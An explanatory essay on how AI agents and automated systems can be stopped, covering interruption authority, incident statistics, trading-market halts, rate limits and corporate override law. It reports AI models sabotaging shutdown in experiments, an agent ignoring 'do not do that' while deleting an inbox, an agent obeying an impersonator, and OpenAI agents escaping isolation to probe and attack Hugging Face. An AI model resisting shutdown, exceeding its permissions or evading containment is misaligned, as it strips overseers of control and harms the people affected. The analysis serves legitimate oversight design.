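Perez argues that stopping a system depends as much on institutional practice as on technology, and that any arrangement for doing so has to settle four questions, which he calls technical affordances (what can be interrupted, how fast and with what side effects), interruption authority (who may interrupt it, and against whose objection), epistemic triggers (what evidence is enough) and epistemic standing (whose knowledge counts). A firm that uses a purchasing agent, for example, has to work out whether it can block payments without blocking orders, whether the night-shift foreman may do so, whether a suspicious e-mail is sufficient reason, and whether anyone will listen to a warehouse worker who says a delivery makes no sense.

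Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the language model, the connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the computer chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and a halt at one may leave work running at another. For example, if the model stops producing text, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If someone cuts off one tool, the program may use another. A halt at any of the six places also doesn't recall messages or payments that have already gone out.

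Coarse controls also make a stop more disruptive than necessary. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

An agent might also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Perez cautions that such experiments are stylised and don't measure how often models resist in real use. He also points out that a model only produces text, which a conventional program turns into actions. People can stop that program by revoking a password or closing an account, whatever the model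 writes. A firm should therefore be able to cut off the purchasing agent's bank access without the agent's cooperation.

The opposite fault is an agent that obeys too readily, so a stop command needs a check on who is giving it. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, then told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and transferred its administrative rights to him.

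### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents by fixed rules. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete.

Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the other 34.

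When nothing stopped the system, the coders judged whether a stop had been possible. In 340 cases, someone had a means of stopping it and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, usually the legal or institutional authority to use a technical means that already existed. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, stayed in use for years despite documented errors because no institution had the job of suspending it. For physical harms and for systems that act on their own, the technology was usually missing.

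| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that don't act on their own | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Systems that act with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

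The 30 autonomous systems that lacked the technology included 15 vehicles and eight robots but only six software agents. A purchasing agent has little in common with a car that fails to detect a lorry, so these figures don't show that firms lack the means to stop their software agents.

A firm also can't use the overall rate of 80% to estimate how often its own stop would fail. The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it.

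Using language models to code the incidents adds further uncertainty. Claude and Codex agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.46 and 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although this adjustment lowers scores sharply when most cases fall into one category. Agreement also doesn't prove that the coding is right, because both models can make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder cases, and changed the coding of five.

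Perez's weakest result is the division between missing authority and missing technology. It has no measure of agreement, and it depends on a coding rule that treats harms from deepfakes as legal gaps, even though no technology can reliably screen out such content beforehand. The finding that most systems kept running without a stop is firmer. Resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share to about 86%.

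### A button that nobody pressed

One of Perez's examples is an accident that didn't involve AI. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

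The danger was visible, pressing the button took no expertise, and anyone was allowed to do it. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign caused the faster response, but they suggest that people use a stop button more readily if they have been told they may.

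Training and a clear rule may not be enough either. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to a study Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. The buyer who could halt the purchasing agent is under similar pressure to let it continue, because halting it has a certain and immediate downside, while the fraud is only suspected.

### A stop message that failed

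In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, tried to stop her AI agent from her phone and couldn't. She had connected OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to her e-mail and told it to confirm before acting. According to PC Gamer (2026), it began deleting her inbox without asking. It continued after she sent messages including "do not do that", and she had to run to the Mac mini it was running on to stop it. An OECD incident entry with AI-generated text, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, reports that hundreds of e-mails were lost.

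Yue was watching and recognised the emergency at once, but her attempts to stop the agent still failed. Her requirement for approval was only an instruction to the agent. A block in the mail account, such as withholding permission to delete, would have worked even if the agent didn't follow that instruction. She also tried to stop the agent through the chat, so it had to interpret her messages. Another user told her afterwards that the word "stop" on its own would have aborted the task, but she had only tried variations on it. The main evidence for the episode is Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that it wasn't real.

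Yue said she had become overconfident because the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She had apparently never needed to stop the agent during those weeks, so she had no evidence from that time about whether the stop worked.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the duties for high-risk systems were postponed in 2026 and will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

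Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but a system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product, is a safety component of one, or serves a listed purpose such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that buys bolts probably meets none of these conditions. Where the article does apply, Perez objects that it requires a stop button but doesn't specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need, or what counts as a safe state. Another article requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system they are using if they have reason to think it poses a risk.

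Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law cover halting a running system. The other four apply to the service or its use. Vietnam's law divides responsibility most fully. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require them to suspend or recall it.

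The count slightly understates how often the law requires a stop. Thirteen of the 40 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires one. If they counted as a single law, the figure would be seven of 28. Perez also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as driving, which may contain their own stopping powers. Even so, a firm using ordinary business agents can't rely on the law to ensure that they have a working stop.

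### Making a stop usable

People who seldom use an emergency stop may not know whether it works. A firm can find out by holding drills. Someone other than the person who set up the purchasing agent should try to halt it on an ordinary working day, from a phone and outside office hours, and then check what kept running. A drill also measures how long stopping takes, which matters because an agent that trades or pays may do damage within seconds. The drill should include an ambiguous warning, because the DuPont operators had an alarm but misinterpreted it.

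The firm also has to define a safe state in advance, because stopping can cause harm. A chemical plant that shuts down abruptly may release the gas it was containing, so trained operators shut it down in a fixed order. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied to hold it. After a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down, following railway instructions. The engine had been maintaining pressure in the air brakes. With it off, the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

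Cutting the power to a purchasing agent is an equally poor plan, because the firm wouldn't know which orders suppliers had accepted, and scheduled payments might still go out. In a safe state, the agent can't access the bank or place new orders, but booked deliveries continue and the log is preserved. A named person has a list of open commitments and a way to buy urgent parts manually.

The people likely to see a danger should have the authority to stop the agent. Since 2017, California has required oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. Giving many people this authority makes misuse more likely, and one British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in a year. A firm that knows its staff should worry less about pranks than about an employee, such as a buyer, who hesitates because her manager might blame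 her for a false alarm. The firm can promise beforehand not to punish a mistaken stop made in good faith.

Firms also need a rule for when nobody responds to an alarm. Under the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, a driver who ran over a warning detonator and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal. A firm could similarly have software block the agent's payments if nobody acknowledges a serious alarm within ten minutes, so that the payments stop even if the person on call is asleep.

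Finally, the firm needs rules for restarting the agent after a halt. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and set no date for its return. They lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before it flew again. Under a similar rule, the purchasing agent would restart only after someone had found the cause, tested a fix and checked the orders placed before the halt. The firm might first let it place orders but not make payments, which also fits the formal model's result that it is better to wait until the risk is clearly below the level that prompted the takeover. Without such a rule, whoever is under the most pressure to get the bolts delivered will probably decide when to restart.

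## What machine speed leaves for a human to do

An emergency stop can't prevent the harm that an agent does before the stop takes effect. How much harm that is depends on the stop latency, which is the time from the start of a harmful action to the moment the agent has stopped. In that time, someone has to detect the harm, decide what to do and carry out the stop. If harm builds up at a steady rate:

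harm before the stop = harm per minute × minutes to detect, decide and act

Suppose a fault makes the purchasing agent repeat an order every two seconds, and each repeat costs the firm 50 euros. The firm loses 1,500 euros a minute. If a buyer notices after ten minutes, takes four more to confirm the fault and one to cut off the agent's access, the firm loses 22,500 euros. A faster stop button would save at most 1,500 euros of this, while an alarm that went off after one minute would save 13,500.

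People can also run out of time when no single action is urgent. If 50 agents each take 20 actions an hour, that makes 1,000 actions. At 30 seconds per action, reviewing them all takes 8.3 hours of work for every hour the agents run, which would require nine reviewers working without breaks. One reviewer could check at most 12% of the actions. If triggers selected 1% of the actions for review, checking those would take five minutes an hour.

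Hiring more reviewers costs money but solves the volume problem. It hardly shortens the time a person needs to recognise a fault and stop it. High volume also adds delay, because requests have to queue. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per request can handle 120 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times vary at random, a request waits about one minute for a decision if 60 arrive per hour, and ten minutes if 114 do. At 114 requests per hour the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and is a poor safeguard against anything urgent.

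### 45 minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unintended orders. Its software placed them without human approval and far faster than anyone could read them, though it wasn't an AI agent. The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

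A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old program on that server could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading. From 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

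The software's speed explains the loss per second, but people were responsible for much of the 45 minutes that the losses continued. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, didn't display the limits and raised no alarms. The technology team looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to make the same error. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

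Knight also received a warning that left people time to act. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automated e-mails that named the error. Nobody acted on the e-mails, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't review. Their importance is easier to see in hindsight, but someone who had read and understood an early one would have had over an hour to find the fault before it cost Knight any money.

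The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average rate, the positions passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight had the technology to enforce such a limit, since one of its trading groups already used an automatic shutdown for some strategies when losses grew too large.

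### How fast a person can take over

Research on automated cars gives a rough lower bound on how long people need to step in. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues covered 129 studies in which drivers had to take back control. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, where nothing urgent was happening and drivers could choose when to take over, they took between 2 and 26 seconds.

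These times measure only how long drivers take to begin to act, and driving well again takes longer. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. Drivers also have an easier job than someone supervising an AI agent, because they can see the road and already know what the controls do. A buyer whose phone wakes her at night has to log in and read a list of orders before she understands what is wrong.

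The following table applies some of these times to Knight's average rate of loss.

| What ends the trading | Time | Loss at Knight's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| An enforced $2 million limit | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| A person who reacts like an average driver | 2.7 seconds | $0.46 million |
| A person who needs as long as a driver to regain steady control | 40 seconds | $6.8 million |
| A rule to disconnect after five minutes without an explanation | 5 minutes | $51 million |
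| What Knight did | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Stopping earlier would probably have cost less than this, because a firm can sell a small position without moving the price against itself. A rule that required staff to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards might have saved around $400 million without any new technology, though no human could have matched the automatic limit.

### A pause of five seconds

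In what became known as the flash crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a machine did stop the trading in time. US share prices, already down that day, fell more than 5% further within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The CFTC regulates US trading in futures, which are contracts to trade something at a later date.

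*The Flash Crash*, a journal article that quotes the regulators' final report, describes how a large seller used an algorithm to sell the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts worth $1.9 billion. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise.

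The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), explained that the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. Five seconds is longer than an average driver needs to grab the wheel, but too short for anyone to have worked out why prices were falling. The safeguard responded to a symptom and so needed no diagnosis, whereas Knight's staff kept trading while they looked for a cause.

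After the pause, the seller's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports, and individual shares continued to fall after the futures had turned. Other automatic pauses contributed to that second fall. CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* reports that many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. Each pause was sensible for the firm that made it, but when many firms withdrew together, few serious offers remained, and some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

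The timing fits closely, but one afternoon isn't enough evidence to prove that the five-second pause caused the recovery. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke. A firm that gives 50 agents the same trigger should also consider what happens if all of them stop at once.

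### Safeguards that trading firms must have

Regulators now require several kinds of automatic trading limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers to block orders that would put a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must check each order before it reaches the market, because afterwards someone else may have accepted it.

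The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when its system failed. Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that it complied, and its chief executive signed the required annual certificate in March 2012. In the assessment, the firm mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

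The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, adds a kill function, which must let a firm cancel all its open orders at once, at every exchange where it trades. This wouldn't have removed the shares Knight had already bought, since it cancels only orders that nobody has yet accepted. The standard requires monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds. It also requires firms to limit how many times a trading strategy may repeat itself. When a strategy reaches that limit, the software must switch it off until a designated employee switches it on again.

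Price bands apply to the whole market instead of a single firm. In the US, trading in a large company's shares must normally stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, futures on US share indices have limits at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, and late in the trading day a move of 3.5% within an hour triggers a two-minute pause.

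| Safeguard | What it blocks | Who stops the trading | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Each order that breaks the limit | Software | Nobody, as later orders within the limit pass |
| Limit on repetition | One trading strategy | Software | A designated employee |
| Kill function | All of a firm's open orders | Usually a person | The firm |
| Price band | Trading in one share | Software | The exchange, after five minutes |

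All of these safeguards do some harm when they are triggered unnecessarily. According to an industry submission published by the CFTC, halts can prevent a price from adjusting to real news. They also interrupt people who have done nothing wrong. Regulators accept this because a short halt does most traders little harm, while a failure like Knight's can move prices for everyone.

### How long people took at Hugging Face

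AI companies are only beginning to adopt comparable rules. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that an incident with AI agents can involve far more activity than people can follow. The agents that took part came from a group of about 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, but agents in the group exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At 30 seconds per message, one person would need about 583 hours to read them all, or nearly 15 weeks of full-time work.

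Hugging Face noticed the attack first, largely thanks to its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI took four more days to trace the attack to its agents, and the scale of the attack took longer still to become clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she still assumed only a few agents were involved when she joined the independent investigation.

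According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher later found that OpenAI's agents had been probing the site as early as 13 May, about two months before the attack. He believes that catching the probing could have prevented the attack. Nobody can be sure of that, and the researchers who reviewed the evidence found no sign that the May activity had led to a breach. OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. As with Knight's e-mails, people would have had plenty of time to react if they had noticed the warning signs.

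CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if they can't resolve it. If 1,200 agents each took 20 actions an hour, they would take 12,000 actions in those 30 minutes. The alert therefore suits problems that develop over hours or days. OpenAI would need to pause the work without waiting for staff if a problem developed faster than that.

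### Whether agents act too fast for people to control

Some people conclude from such cases that humans can't control AI agents at all, because agents act faster than people can react, and people can't control what they can't react to in time. Both premises need qualifying.

Harm doesn't always follow immediately when an agent acts quickly. The purchasing agent can place an order in a second, but the buyer can still correct a mistake at her morning review if the supplier accepts cancellations until then. An override can prevent lasting harm if the stop latency is shorter than the time until the harm becomes irreversible. That time may be a day or more for an order of bolts and a few seconds for an instant bank transfer.

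Even with a long grace period, a person can reverse only a limited number of actions. If the agent places 1,000 wrong orders overnight, the buyer has to cancel all of them before the suppliers' deadlines. At 30 seconds each, this takes over eight hours, so she needs a way to cancel them together.

A principal can also slow the agent down. Perez compares this to a speed limit for trains. Physics sets the distance a train needs to brake at a given speed, and no law can change that, but a speed limit can keep the distance short enough. There are several ways to slow an agent, and each has a drawback.

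A rate limit caps how much the agent can do in a given time. The purchasing agent normally places about 12 orders an hour. With a cap of 30, the fault that repeats an order every two seconds would cost the firm at most 1,500 euros an hour instead of 90,000. Even if nobody noticed for two hours, the firm would lose at most 3,000 euros. The cap works even when nobody knows which orders are wrong. But if a flood closes a supplier's factory and the plant needs 60 replacement orders, half of them have to wait an hour. The cap also doesn't restrict the size of each order, so the firm needs a limit on value as well.

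A delay holds an action for a fixed time before it takes effect. The firm might hold every payment to a new bank account for 24 hours. If it makes 30 such payments a month and each delay costs 2 euros in lost discounts and annoyed suppliers, the rule costs 60 euros a month. It pays for itself if it prevents one 5,000-euro fraud in about seven years. But the delay prevents fraud only if somebody uses the 24 hours to check with the supplier by phone.

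With staged release, the agent starts on a small part of the work, such as one factory or one group of suppliers, and takes on more if nothing goes wrong. The firm has to wait longer for the full benefit, and the method is useful only if each stage does some of the real work. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the trading programme the code was written for didn't begin until 1 August, so the earlier days can't have shown how it would handle the programme's orders.

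Some actions can instead take effect immediately but remain reversible for a while. Exchanges did this after the flash crash by cancelling the most extreme trades. However, the other party can't rely on the deal until the period ends. Someone who bought shares cheaply that afternoon might already have resold them when the purchase was cancelled, which is why CME Group asked for uniform rules, set beforehand, on which trades an exchange may cancel. Suppliers may also charge more if the purchasing agent can cancel any order within a week.

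Slowing down does the most harm where speed is the reason for using a machine. A trading firm that waits loses to faster firms, and a company under attack can't delay its defences until people meet in the morning. Most business tasks are less urgent. An order for bolts can usually go out an hour late without disrupting the factory.

The argument from speed therefore holds only for actions that cause serious, irreversible harm almost at once and that the principal can't reasonably delay. A person standing by to intervene offers very little protection against these. The principal can refuse to delegate them, limit how much harm each one can do, or rely on an automatic stop. An automatic stop needs a sign that software can recognise in time, such as an unusual number of orders. A single well-forged invoice for a normal amount may give no such sign, in which case only a limit on the payment's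 size reduces the loss. Software that judges individual actions, such as the classifier in Claude Code, can catch some of these cases, but it also misses some dangerous actions.

### Whether an automatic stop counts as human control

When a safeguard halts an agent within a second, no human decided to halt it, so whether people are still in control depends on what control requires.

One view is that control means judging the case at hand. The person who set the cap of 30 orders an hour had never heard of the flood, and would have let the replacement orders through if someone had asked her that night. The cap would also let through a fraudulent order that was the tenth of the hour. She didn't decide either case, and she may not even have chosen the number, since many firms keep the software's default. If the law or a firm's policy requires a human to consider each case, an automatic stop doesn't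 meet that requirement.

The opposing view is that people control many things by giving instructions in advance. A customer who tells her bank to refuse any transfer above 1,000 euros controls her account while she is asleep, because the bank would have acted differently if she had chosen differently. She also had a quiet moment to think when she set the limit, unlike Knight's staff on the morning of 1 August. This is the anticipatory mode of oversight that Baum and Laux describe.

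Both views are partly right, because they concern different decisions. An automatic stop gives the principal control over the rule but not over the individual case. That is enough when a wrong stop only delays some bolts. When stopping can itself do serious harm, as it can in a chemical plant, the principal also needs to have worked out a safe state for the system to stop in.

The principal also needs real control over the rule. They should know roughly what the threshold will block, have seen it work in a test, find out each time it acts, and be able to change it. Knight's $2 million limit met none of these conditions in any useful sense, because it blocked nothing. The chief executive's signature didn't give him control either, because the controls he certified had serious gaps that he didn't know about.

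The EU's limit on repetition combines the two kinds of control. Software can switch off the strategy in time, and an employee then decides whether to switch it on again. She doesn't have to hurry, because the strategy is no longer doing any damage. The five-second pause in the flash crash ended automatically before anyone could have formed a judgement, whereas a two-minute pause at least lets a trader check the news.

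A buyer could have the same role for the purchasing agent. The software blocks the 31st order in an hour, and she finds out why before the agent continues. She will take these blocks seriously only if they are rare. If orders arrive independently at an average of 12 an hour, a cap of 15 would stop the agent about 26 times a month when nothing was wrong, and she would soon restart it without looking. A cap of 20 would stop it about twice a month, and a cap of 30 almost never. Real orders come in clusters, so the firm should look at its own busiest hours before picking a cap.

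## How companies divide delegated and reserved powers

A buyer who caps an agent's orders in advance and reviews only the blocked ones is doing what companies have long done with their managers. A large company may have thousands of shareholders, who meet perhaps once a year and can't run it, so they elect a board of directors. The board might meet once a month and can't run the company day to day either, so it appoints a chief executive, who delegates most of the work to managers and staff. At each level, the people who delegate must settle which decisions to keep and when they may overrule the people below them.

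A board usually reserves some decisions for itself, such as whether to buy another company, although managers may prepare the purchase. Shareholders instead leave the management of the business to the directors, but in Britain they normally keep a reserve power to overrule them on any part of it.

In the terms used for human oversight, the board is "in the loop" for a reserved decision, so if it never discusses the purchase, the company doesn't buy. Shareholders with a reserve power are "on the loop", so the company builds a new warehouse the directors have chosen even if the shareholders never discuss it. A reserved decision takes up the board's time whenever the matter arises, but a reserve power takes up almost none of the shareholders' time until they use it.

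| Power | Who holds it | What happens if the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved decision | The board | The company doesn't act |
| Reserve power | The shareholders | The directors' decision stands |
| Power to revoke a delegation | The board | The manager continues to decide |
| Veto over a listed decision | An investor | The company doesn't act |

### The British model articles

The articles of association are a British company's constitution. A company that does not register its own gets a standard set, which for private companies is in Schedule 1 of *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*. Under article 3, the directors are responsible for managing the business and may use all the company's powers to do so, unless the articles provide otherwise.

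Article 4 gives shareholders a reserve power to instruct the directors, by special resolution, to take or not to take a specified action. Such a resolution needs 75% of the votes, according to a guide from Queen Mary University of London, so anyone with more than a quarter of the votes can block it. Because the action must be specified, shareholders can forbid the purchase of a particular warehouse, but an instruction to be more prudent would probably have no effect.

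The resolution also doesn't invalidate anything the directors have already done. If they sign a contract for the warehouse on Monday and the shareholders vote against it on Friday, the contract stands. The shareholders can at most direct the board to try to cancel it or to resell the building. This protects the seller, who would otherwise have to worry that a corporate customer's shareholders might undo the sale.

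The power works only on future actions, so its slowness matters. Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders with 5% of the votes can require the directors to call a meeting. The directors then have 21 days to send out the notice and may set the meeting up to 28 days after that. A board that expects to lose the vote can therefore delay it for up to seven weeks. Shareholders may also learn of a decision late, because article 50 gives them no general right to inspect the company's records. The power is useful in a lasting disagreement about the company's direction, but hardly useful in an emergency.

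The board can overrule its own managers much faster. Article 5 lets directors delegate any of their powers to any person or committee, on any terms, and revoke the delegation or change its terms. Any director can call a board meeting without written notice, the directors can take part from different places, and a simple majority decides. If the board learned at noon that a manager was about to sign a ruinous contract, it could withdraw his authority that afternoon.

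This division of powers works only if the board knows what the manager is doing. In the UK Supreme Court case *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Costa (Appellant)* (2026), a company and its investors had agreed to work in good faith towards a sale by the end of 2019. The company delegated the sale process exclusively to one director, Francesco Costa. He thought a later sale would be better for the company, so he pursued one without telling the board. The court upheld an order that he buy out the investor who had sued. Costa's belief that he was serving the company didn't excuse him, because he had denied the other directors the chance to decide whether to change course. The law firm Burges Salmon concludes that a director who disagrees with the board's course must argue the point openly and may not conceal the disagreement or rewrite the mandate.

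### Why a majority of shareholders lost in 1906

The leading English case on overruling directors is *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate Co Ltd v Cuninghame*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1906. McDiarmid, a shareholder who owned 1,202 of the company's 2,700 shares, wanted the company to sell its assets to another company. At a meeting, he and his allies cast 1,502 votes for the sale. The directors thought the sale was a bad idea and refused, so McDiarmid sued them in the company's name.

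McDiarmid's 1,502 votes were 56% of all the shares. The company's articles gave the directors the general power of management, including the power to sell property, subject to rules that shareholders might make by a three-quarters majority. He would have needed 2,025 votes if every share had been voted. The court held that a simple majority could not give the directors orders, because that would have made the three-quarters requirement pointless.

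McDiarmid's side argued that directors were the shareholders' agents, so it would be absurd to let them ignore the shareholders' instructions. Lord Collins, the senior judge, answered that the majority was not the principal. The directors acted for the company as a whole, including the shareholders who had voted against the sale or had not voted. All the shareholders had joined under articles that let the directors manage the business unless three quarters of the votes went against them, so the majority could change the directors' instructions only by that procedure.

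The rule can prevent shareholders from using an override to escape their own debts, as a later case, *John Shaw & Sons (Salford) Ltd v Shaw* (1935), shows. Two brothers owed money to their family company. Under a settlement, independent directors took charge of its finances, and when the brothers didn't pay, those directors sued them on the company's behalf. The brothers held most of the shares, so they got a shareholders' meeting to order an end to the lawsuit just before the hearing. The Court of Appeal ignored the order. Greer, one of the judges, explained that shareholders who dislike how directors use their powers can alter the articles or decline to re-elect them, but can't take over the powers themselves.

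This protection means that owners with 74% of the votes may be unable to stop the board from doing something they think foolish. But under section 168 of the Companies Act 2006, a simple majority can dismiss a director, whatever the articles provide. (McDiarmid didn't have this option, because his company's articles also required three quarters to remove a director.) British shareholders therefore need more votes to correct a single decision than to replace the people who made it. One rationale is that directors who carry out a decision they opposed can blame the shareholders if it fails, while a new board has to answer for its own choices. Dismissal is also the more practical power because it needs fewer votes, and directors who expect to lose a vote on their jobs may give way before anyone calls it.

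### A founder's veto in Delaware

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law protects the board more. Section 141(a) of its General Corporation Law puts a company's business and affairs under the board's management or direction, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate is the company's publicly filed founding document, and amending it normally requires a shareholder vote. Shareholders also elect directors and vote on certain fundamental changes, such as most mergers, but Delaware has no default rule like article 4, and they have no general power to instruct the board.

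Investors who want more control often get it by contract. The investment bank Moelis & Company signed such a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, when it went public in 2014. He held 96.8% of the votes at the time, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), but the contract would still protect him after he sold many of his shares. The board needed his written consent for 18 kinds of decision that covered most of what a board does, including borrowing large sums, issuing shares and appointing senior officers.

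A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, held that the consent requirements violated section 141(a). The court regarded the founder's contract as an arrangement for governing the company that left the directors unable to use their own judgement on most important matters. It distinguished this from an ordinary commercial contract, which may limit a company's choices, as when a lender forbids further borrowing. Moelis could have had much the same powers if the company had put them in its certificate.

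It matters whether a veto appears in a company's certificate of incorporation or in a contract. Anyone buying shares can learn from the certificate who controls the company, and later changes to it require a vote. A board can sign a contract on its own, perhaps under pressure from the person who gains from it, and so bind directors whom shareholders elect years later. Defenders of these contracts argue that investors had relied on them for decades, that public companies disclose them, and that a founder or a venture capital fund may refuse to invest without them.

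Within months, the legislature sided with the investors by adding Section 122(18), in force since August 2024. It lets a company promise current or future shareholders, by contract, that it won't take certain actions without their consent. The board must approve the contract, and the company must receive something in return. The contract can't include anything that would be unlawful in a certificate of incorporation, and directors still owe the company their usual duties when they sign or perform it. The amendment didn't apply to lawsuits already pending, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

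On 20 January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 decision because the fund had sued too late. The result depended on whether the contract was void, meaning it never had any legal effect, or only voidable, meaning a court could set it aside if someone objected in time. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* that the test was whether the company had any lawful means of achieving the same thing. The company could have used its certificate, so the contract was at most voidable. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the fund's claim arose in 2014 and the court applied a three-year time limit.

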